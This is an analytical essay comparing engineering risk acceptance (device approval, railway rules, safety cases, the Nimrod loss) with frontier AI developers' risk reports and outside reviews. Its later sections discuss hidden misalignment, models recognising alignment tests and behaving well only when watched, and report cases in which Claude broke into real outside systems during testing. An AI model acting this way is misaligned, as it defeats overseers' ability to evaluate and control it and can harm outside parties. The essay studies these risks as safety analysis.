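In 2015, patients' views were one reason the FDA approved the Maestro, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in a nerve between the brain and the stomach. The target was for patients with a working implant to lose 10 percentage points more of their excess weight than the control group, but in the main trial the difference was 8.5. In a survey the FDA had sponsored, some patients said they would accept the risks of such a device for about that much weight loss.

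A medical device's risk can be unacceptable even when the device is much better than no treatment. In October 2007, Medtronic stopped selling the Sprint Fidelis, a thin defibrillator lead that about 268,000 patients had received. After 30 months, about 2.3% of these leads had failed, compared with 0.9% of an older Medtronic lead. Most patients were probably still better off with a Fidelis than without a defibrillator. But they could have had the older lead, so the benefit of having a defibrillator could not justify the additional failures.

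### As safe as what came before

Firms can avoid saying how many deaths are tolerable by comparing a new product with an existing one. French railways use a principle called GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because only overall safety is compared, designers can trade one risk for another. A driverless metro could have more accidents at the platform edge if it had correspondingly fewer collisions.

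European railway law also allows engineers to accept a risk by comparing the new system with a reference system, provided the two have similar functions and interfaces and operate in similar conditions. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today, so an engineer can't justify a new signalling system by comparing it with one from the 1950s that no regulator would now accept.

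In 2017, a German government ethics commission proposed a similar test for automated driving. Authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". The result depends on which human drivers the vehicles are compared with. The average crash rate for human drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a stricter standard by comparing automated vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers.

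It is also hard to measure the difference before the vehicles are in wide use. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 that an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the US average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. (This is the 3/*n* rule again.)

The overall balance can also be positive while some people are worse off. Suppose human drivers in one city kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians would face a 50% higher risk in exchange for making people in cars safer. The German commission objected to this kind of exchange, at least in unavoidable accidents, where it said that those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

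### A hip with 95 ancestors

The weaknesses of comparison are clearest in the 510(k) route. Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission reach the American market this way. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It may use different technology if this raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the maker shows that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Makers often show this with laboratory tests and no clinical trial.

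The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an earlier device, in a chain that can go back to products sold before 1976, when Congress gave the FDA its main powers over devices. The FDA never assessed the safety of many of those early products. The US Supreme Court said in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that the process focused on equivalence, not safety.

Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced one such chain in a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The ASR XL was an artificial hip made by DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, in which a metal ball moved in a metal cup. DePuy obtained clearance for it without a clinical trial. The researchers found 95 earlier devices in the chain, going back more than five decades, including early metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

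DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after about 93,000 patients had received them. Friction between the ball and cup released metal particles that could damage the surrounding tissue. In the joint registry for England and Wales, about 13% of patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. Britain's health technology institute, NICE, had a fixed benchmark at the time of no more than 10% within ten years. The ASR failed that test, although it had passed the comparison with its predecessors.

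Small differences can accumulate along such a chain even if everyone is honest. Suppose each new device fails 5% more often than its predicate, and the usual tests can't detect a difference that small. After 20 steps the failure rate is about 2.7 times the original (1.05²⁰), even though every comparison has shown equivalence. A maker can also borrow features from different predicates and create a combination that nobody has tried in patients.

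In 2016 the FDA began to require makers of metal-on-metal total hips to provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, and none of these products is still sold in the United States under 510(k) clearance. The railway rule might have prevented the problem earlier, because the abandoned hips were unlikely to have qualified for approval as new products. Comparison with an existing product seems to work fairly well if that product is good by today's standards and somebody checks how the new one performs in use.

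### What Anthropic counts as a benefit

Anthropic has the most explicit benefit-risk procedure of the leading AI developers. It requires each of its risk reports to include a separate assessment of each threat and an explanation of whether the benefits justify the identified risks, and if so why. Device makers similarly evaluate individual risks and then the overall residual risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Most of the benefits it listed depend on its being a leading AI company. It can develop safeguards that other developers may copy, show that the safeguards are affordable, and advise governments with more authority than an outsider would have. It can also put extra effort into useful applications. For example, more than 10,000 scientists had used its connections to scientific literature in the previous 28 days, and nonprofits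 received discounts of 70–75%.

A medical device maker could not count most of this list as benefits. ISO 14971 defines a benefit as a good effect that *using the device* has on someone's health, patient care or public health. Medtronic could not have justified keeping a faulty lead on sale by arguing that the revenue paid for heart research, or that a strong Medtronic would set a good example to other manufacturers. The scientists' use of Claude would count under a wider version of that definition, but Anthropic's influence on the industry would not.

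It isn't unreasonable for Anthropic to consider its influence, because it is deciding whether to remain a frontier developer as well as whether to release a particular model. But the benefits of influence are hard to check, and the company didn't estimate their size or say how high the risk would have to be to outweigh them. Anthropic considered the risks low, so there was not yet much risk for the benefits to justify. It expected the benefits to become more important to its argument if the risks rose.

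Anthropic also acknowledged that it might be helping others to build dangerous models sooner, a harm it could not estimate. Competitors can train their own models on Claude's answers, work out Anthropic's methods, or attract investment because Anthropic has shown that the business pays. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and regulation, though it might also help democratic countries keep their lead. Anthropic did not know whether speeding up AI was good or bad overall, and called this a "meaningful" caveat to its conclusion that the risks were low.

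By the time of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) in August, the company had raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). It did not plan to release its strongest internal model, but it was not slowing down development in general.

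Based on a new list of benefits, Anthropic again concluded that its continued development of AI passed a cost-benefit test. The list, as summarised by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, includes the delayed and restricted release of a model with strong hacking abilities, support for state safety laws, refusals to assist with some kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the publication of the risk reports themselves.

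Mowshowitz sees some merit in the list but objects that Anthropic obviously can't be objective about the result. ISO 14971 also lets the manufacturer judge first, but for a high-risk device such as a defibrillator, the FDA then examines the evidence and can refuse approval. Nobody outside Anthropic has that power over its conclusion.

### From absolute limits to competitors' models

Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the early versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. As an exception, Anthropic might lower its requirements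 if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and created a serious risk, since Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger.

The version that replaced it in February 2026 made this reasoning central. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one of them paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

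The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a product adds compared with some baseline. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) say in their safety frameworks that they consider their models' risk relative to competitors' models, according to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. Other baselines are possible, such as a world in which attackers have no AI, or only models from 2023.

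Anthropic distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk, which it defines as the risk from the whole industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. Absolute risk is a useful test because a company can't pass it by pointing to a worse competitor. In February, Anthropic judged the risk from new biological weapons to be low by both measures, so it did not need to rely on other developers' behaviour.

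If Anthropic relies on a marginal argument while the industry's risk is high, its policy requires the risk report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The Trust has no financial stake in the company and helps choose its directors.

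Anthropic also makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, unless it loses its lead |
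| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation that caused the change of policy, in which a close competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the table doesn't cover, and its delay in November suggests it meant this. But it has not committed to pausing in those cases. Even the commitments in the table may rarely apply, because they require clear or strong evidence about competitors, who keep much of the relevant information secret.

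OpenAI's provision is narrower. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and, to avoid a race to the bottom, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

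These conditions are sensible, but the third only requires OpenAI's safeguards to be stronger than those of the competitor that prompted the change. If that company's filter blocked 50% of dangerous requests, an OpenAI filter that blocked 60% would meet the condition. The main constraint is OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

### Would it help if one developer stopped?

The collective-action argument depends on the empirical claim that the world is safer with a careful developer in the race than without one. To see what this requires, suppose, with invented figures, that a careful company's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and a careless competitor's have a 10 in 1,000 chance. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total yearly risk falls from about 11 to 10 in 1,000.

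So staying in the race reduces the total risk only if it lowers the competitor's risk by more than a tenth, or 1 in 1,000. The careful company might achieve this by inventing cheap safeguards that the competitor adopts, or by persuading a government to regulate both companies. But its presence might also make the competitor hurry. If this raised the competitor's risk by a tenth, the total would be 12 in 1,000, compared with 10 in 1,000 if the careful company left the race.

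Anthropic's caveat about acceleration concerns this effect. Mowshowitz thinks the pressure from Anthropic is already having a large impact on OpenAI. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks after Anthropic did, and several developers have adopted similar safeguards, which is evidence that Anthropic has also influenced its competitors for the better. It is very hard to say which effect is larger, and a company that profits from continuing to compete has an obvious reason to believe that its influence is good.

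Developers also have options between stopping for good and continuing at full speed. OpenAI remained one of the leading developers after its two-week training pause, and Mowshowitz remarks drily that "we did not lose to China". This is little evidence of what a two-year pause would do, but it weakens the claim that a developer can't delay at all unless its competitors agree to do the same.

### When every company points to the others

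Considering only marginal risk can also lead every company to leave a large danger out of its risk assessment. Imagine that 1,000 people a year seek a model's help with an attack, and that company A's safeguards let 100 of them through. Company B then releases an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards. If the same 100 people could get help from either model, B has added nothing to the risk. But A can now make the same argument about its own model, so each company's marginal risk is zero even though 100 attackers a year get help.

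Neither company could reduce that number by improving only its own safeguards, because the attackers would use the other company's model. This is the strongest argument for treating the problem as industry-wide. It is also a reason to distrust each company's claim to be harmless, because together they are responsible for 100 successful attackers and neither accepts responsibility for any of them.

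The figure of zero also assumes that the two models fail for exactly the same people. If success depends partly on luck, an attacker who fails with one model may succeed with the other. If every attacker tried both, with an independent 10% chance of success on each, 19% would succeed at least once. The number of successful attackers would rise from 100 to 190, so B's release would almost double the risk even though its safeguards were no worse than A's.

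Over time, the baseline drifts, as it did with the hip implants. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the most dangerous one already available, no single release looks like a large step. A developer can prevent this by fixing the baseline to a date. For its threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests measuring how much a model helps relative to a world that has only the best models of 2023.

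But a company can also change the threshold. Anthropic reworded this one in May 2026, between its two risk reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August, Anthropic reported that its models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold.

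That looks like moving the limit to fit the result, but the change made the threshold stricter in one respect and looser in another. The old wording applied only to weapons far more destructive than COVID-19, while the new wording includes weapons comparable to it. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger better, which may be true. Still, a limit is a weaker check on a company if the company can rewrite it as its models get close.

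### People who never agreed to the risk

The defibrillator patient bears the risk and gets the benefit, and can read about the risk of a cracked lead, ask a doctor and refuse the operation. But someone who refuses to use chatbots could still die in a pandemic that a chatbot helped to start.

People who live near a chemical plant did not choose its risks, which is one reason HSE sets a stricter limit for the public than for workers. ISO 14971 also covers harm to people other than the patient, such as a nurse exposed to radiation from an X-ray machine. The benefit to the patient does not reduce the nurse's risk, so the maker adds shielding and the hospital limits the nurse's dose.

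AI developers could reply that almost everyone, including people who never use their models, stands to gain from them, for example through better medicines. That may well be true, and societies do accept some risk on behalf of people who live near power stations or under flight paths. But they usually do so through governments, and voters could remove the ministers who made the decision about Canvey Island. Approval by a company's board and trust is a useful check on its executives, but it doesn't give the company a mandate to accept risks for the rest of the world.

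### Could a car maker blame its competitors?

Courts have mostly rejected arguments much like a hypothetical car supplier's claim that its brakes fail no more often than the cheapest competitor's. The supplier might instead admit that its brakes are dangerous, but claim that customers would otherwise buy something worse.

The classic American case concerns the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928 it and another tug lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so neither crew heard the forecasts that would have made them take shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available precaution. Industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but the court decides what the law requires.

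Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a similar position in 2009, in the case of a driver whose side airbags had gone off on a potholed road without a collision. The court said that an industry's usual precautions can fall behind technical progress, and so behind what the law requires. The manufacturer had to consider what the state of science and technology made possible when it put the car on the market.

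In engineering, a competitor's safer design can show that a company should have done better, as the older lead did for the Sprint Fidelis, but a competitor's more dangerous design usually doesn't excuse the company's own. Anthropic's commitment to try to match a competitor's better safeguards fits this pattern, while a provision for lowering safeguards after a competitor's release does not.

The 510(k) route is an exception, since a maker can get clearance by comparing its device with a mediocre earlier one. But clearance doesn't protect the company from lawsuits over the design, as the Supreme Court ruled in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. Johnson & Johnson later agreed to pay billions of dollars to patients with ASR hips.

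The second argument, that customers would otherwise buy something worse, sounds odd from a car supplier mainly because its competitors have to obey the same law. If a competitor's brakes are dangerous, a regulator can order a recall, so other suppliers don't have to compete by selling brakes that are only slightly safer. Amodei's proposed legislation would put AI developers in the United States in a similar position. But it would not bind developers in other countries, and once one of them has published a model's weights, no regulator can recall the copies.

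## Writing the safety case and having it approved

In many industries, a company justifies its decision to accept a risk by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Someone outside the project then checks the argument and may reject it. Frontier AI developers now write such arguments too and have begun to let outsiders review them, but those outsiders usually can't stop a release.

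### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. ISO 26262 requires a safety case for any item with an ASIL, and the FDA recommends that makers of infusion pumps submit one.

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the valve closes within two seconds". Evidence is a record that helps show whether the claim is true, such as a test result. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw all three as a diagram, with one claim at the top and smaller claims branching out below it.

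For the chemical reactor in the earlier example, the top claim might be that it will burst no more than once in 10,000 years. The argument is that a burst requires the cooling, the operator's response to the alarm and the automatic shut-off all to fail. The expected frequency is therefore 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.004 = 0.00008 a year, or once in 12,500 years. The supporting claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
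|---|---|
| Cooling fails 0.2 times a year | Two failures in ten years of plant records |
| The operator fails to act on 1 alarm in 10 | Timed drills |
| The shut-off hardware fails 4 times in 1,000 demands | Failure rates of the parts, with the valve tested every three months |
| The alarm and the shut-off fail independently | Wiring diagrams that show no shared sensor, controller or power supply |
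| No software mistake will prevent the shut-off | Records of development and testing to SIL 2 |

The last claim has no failure rate, so the calculation leaves it out. A reader has to judge separately how much weight to give the development records.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Suppose a reviewer finds from the reactor's maintenance log that staff have been testing the valve every nine months instead of every three. The shut-off would then fail about 9 times in 1,000 demands, and the reactor would burst almost twice as often as the limit allows.

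A second reviewer might accept the plant records but object that they cover too short a period. Two failures in ten years are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as 0.63 a year, three times the figure in the calculation. A third might accept the wiring diagrams but notice that one technician calibrates both pressure sensors and could make the same mistake on each.

The company can respond by changing the plant, finding better evidence or making a weaker claim. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on assurance for decades, want safety-case writers to record each defeater and how they dealt with it. Writers tend to look for evidence that the system is safe, and a list of failed objections offers some protection against that bias. A reviewer who only checks that every claim has a document attached would have missed all the problems above.

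### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air pipe close to one of the tanks. Engineers had created the danger over decades by adding first a cooling system that used hot air from the engines, and later equipment for refuelling in flight.

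BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but the ministry's project team believed the work was complete. The safety case included the risk of fire in the area where the fire probably started, but rated it as tolerable.

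Haddon-Cave found that almost everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The ministry had also hired an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, which supported the result without properly checking BAE's reports. A standard can require an adviser to be independent, as QinetiQ was, but that independence did no good because QinetiQ didn't read the reports carefully.

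Haddon-Cave proposed calling safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of confirming safety. According to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. Specialists now use "paper safety" for a case used merely to approve what a company has already decided.

### Who may assess an engineer's work

Both functional safety standards require more independent assessors for more dangerous functions.

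| Level | Who has to assess the work |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person who did not do it |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation if the design is new or complex |
| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |
| ASIL A | No assessment required |
| ASIL B | Another person, if the company carries out the recommended assessment |
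| ASIL C | Someone from a different team |
| ASIL D | Someone from a different department or organisation, with separate management, resources and authority over release |

IEC 61508 also requires the more independent assessor at SIL 2 and SIL 3 if the company has little experience with similar designs. This condition would apply to a frontier model. ISO 26262 requires a reviewer with ASIL D independence for the hazard analysis, whatever the final ASIL. This is sensible because a mistake in that analysis could make the ASIL too low, which could make every later check less independent.

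Under ISO 26262, an assessor recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, and the company then decides whether to start production. In the United States, no regulator has to approve that decision. The car maker certifies that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which do not include ISO 26262. The road safety agency, NHTSA, tests some cars it buys from dealers and can order a recall.

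Medical device makers have less freedom. The FDA itself examines the evidence for high-risk devices before they are sold. In the European Union, makers of the simplest devices mostly certify their own products, but makers of other devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.

Notified bodies charge the manufacturers they inspect, and a dishonest manufacturer can deceive them. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years and hid this from its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, which announced its inspections in advance. European rules now require some inspections to be unannounced.

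### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Anthropic's closest equivalent to a safety case is its risk report. The first, a trial version called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers the period up to 15 July. Its section on misalignment deals mainly with Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger unreleased system called Model 2. *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily, including to write software and generate training data. A misaligned Model 2 could therefore damage its successors.

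Anthropic builds the argument from eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which means they would probably struggle to do serious damage without being noticed. Five more claims cover three ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe:

| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful | Whether safeguards would prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
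| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, and present only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |

The other two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough threats, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

Much of the argument depends on the bottom row. Anthropic is only moderately confident that its safeguards would work against a model that was thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing, so it mostly has to show that no such model exists. It gives four reasons. Experience with earlier models makes hidden misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment make it "somewhat unlikely", and so does an examination of how the company trained these particular models. Its alignment tests make it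 "unlikely". Anthropic concludes that together these reasons make it "very unlikely".

Whether they do depends on how independent they are. Suppose earlier experience suggests a 10% chance of hidden misalignment, and the alignment tests would expose 80% of misaligned models with no false alarms. A model that passes would then have about a 2% chance of being misaligned. If models often recognise the tests and behave well, the tests might expose only 20% of misaligned models, and the chance would be about 8%. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument, along with the possibility that its models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

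Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment to "low" in August, though it thought the evidence could still support "very low". Readers can learn from words like these whether the risk has risen or fallen, but little about how large it is. In the 1950s Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, asked colleagues what they had meant when they agreed to write "serious possibility" in an intelligence estimate. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

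A safety case can also fail because a safeguard it relies on is not running. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company then raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". The lapse is comparable to failing to test a valve on time. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the gap, but it had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

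### What assurance specialists object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, published the most detailed criticism of AI safety cases in March 2026. Their main complaint is that AI researchers mostly propose to write a safety case only when a model is ready for release, and to argue from tests that found nothing badly wrong. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system goes out of use, so it records why each design decision made the system safer. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

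They also found mistakes in the arguments themselves. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Other AI researchers have suggested turning successful safety cases into fixed standards, but safety cases are meant to let companies argue from their own circumstances. Some would write separate cases for separate stages, such as the first stage of training, but this could hide problems that arise between stages.

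The York researchers also disagree with a suggestion that evidence about a company's safety culture matters only for less capable systems. They argue that the opposite may be true, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands needs a careful organisation around it. The Nimrod inquiry supports their argument.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues, who are among the researchers they criticise, had anticipated the objection about timing. Their 2024 framework, which influenced much of the later work, deliberately concentrated on release decisions, but they noted that developers could adapt it to decisions about further training. Anthropic's August report also covers models in internal use, and one of the report's four reasons concerns how Anthropic trained them. A more fundamental difficulty is that engine designers know fairly well which choices make an engine safer, while AI researchers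 know much less about which training choices produce a well-behaved model. A complete record of training choices would still help, but it could not support as strong a conclusion as a record of an engine's design choices.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects the method for a different reason. He thinks that arguing for a conclusion distorts people's thinking and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides seem to worry about authors who know the desired answer before they start.

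### METR's reviews

In its reviews of Anthropic's arguments, METR has usually agreed with the conclusion but found fault with the reasoning. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but considered several of the supporting claims weak. It based its agreement partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks.

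METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it reviewed the claim in Anthropic's February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

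With only the original evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because later tests supported the conclusion, as did the absence of any reports that the model had automated an important field. An engineering assessor could have sent such a case back before the product went on sale, but this model was already on the market.

METR reviewed the two main sections of the August report separately, covering misalignment in its October review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic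 Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR had much better access for the November review, on automated research. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself. As discussed earlier under thresholds, METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold.

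The review also showed that Anthropic had described its research speedup differently to the public and to METR. The public report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the best estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was not false, but it left out an important doubt about whether the speedup had passed the threshold of 2.

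In its own assessment, published separately the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The next day, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and judged from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

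Outsiders can't retrace METR's reasoning in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removal, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. The concern is serious because a report on dangerous acceleration could contribute to that acceleration.

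The FDA also keeps trade secrets out of the documents it publishes, but it can refuse approval based on evidence that only it has seen. METR's main power is to inform the public, so each redaction weakens METR more than it would the FDA. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full version.

### Who decides, and who watches from inside

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also approve any report that relies heavily on comparison with competitors. Employees who did not write the report may challenge it, and Anthropic gave an internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it had removed from the public version of an earlier report. The August report includes Claude's own review of the misalignment argument. This review may well find useful reasons to doubt the argument, but no engineering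 standard would accept a product as the assessor of its own safety.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on whether safeguards are sufficient. The leadership then decides, under the supervision of a board committee. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 describe safety cases as an aspiration, so the company has not yet promised to produce one for each important decision. Google DeepMind uses safety cases for models that reach its thresholds, and an internal body approves them.

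In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. The arrangement began on 15 October. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six members of METR received company computers, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic no longer has a veto over what they publish, though it can still require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish their own findings within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential material and ask for delays.

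Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit. METR also lacks the legal powers of a bank supervisor.

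These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but a friendly reviewer with no power can still be useful, as METR's criticisms in May show. Even preparing for a review can expose a problem. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude broke into real outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

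METR also wants assessors to do more than review a company's own argument. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating outside their developers' control, and recommends repeating such assessments at regular intervals. Regular assessments suit AI better than a single approval before release, because a company's staff may use a powerful model for months before it is released.

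### What the law requires

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. Its law, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires an audit every year from 2028. California requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model, but does not require developers to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, focuses on published frameworks and incident reports.

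Before releasing a model, a developer that signs the European Union's Code of Practice must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must also have independent outside experts evaluate the model, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified. The AI Office does not license models, but it can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

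The usefulness of an audit will depend on the standard the auditor applies. If auditors check each developer against its own framework, a company with vague promises will pass more easily than one with precise promises, so audits could discourage companies from being precise. American car makers also approve their own products, but the federal standards they certify against include measurable requirements, such as stopping distances, which NHTSA can check on a test track. No state has set comparable limits for AI models.

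## Keeping the acceptance valid after release

The reactor's safety case assumed that the cooling would fail about once in five years and that staff would test the shut-off valve every three months. If either assumption is wrong, the plant may no longer meet the limit. Engineering firms therefore accept a risk only on certain conditions, and have routines for checking those conditions and reopening the decision. AI developers have begun to do the same, but they replace their products much faster and can't withdraw some of them.

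### Proof tests

Staff look for hidden faults in a shut-off valve with periodic proof tests. By the earlier formula, λT/2, the average probability of failure on demand grows in proportion to T, the time between tests. For the valve that sticks once in 50 years, the failure rate λ is 0.02 a year:

| Time between tests | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.0025 |
| 6 months | 0.005 |
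| 1 year | 0.01 |
| 2 years | 0.02 |
| 5 years | 0.05 |

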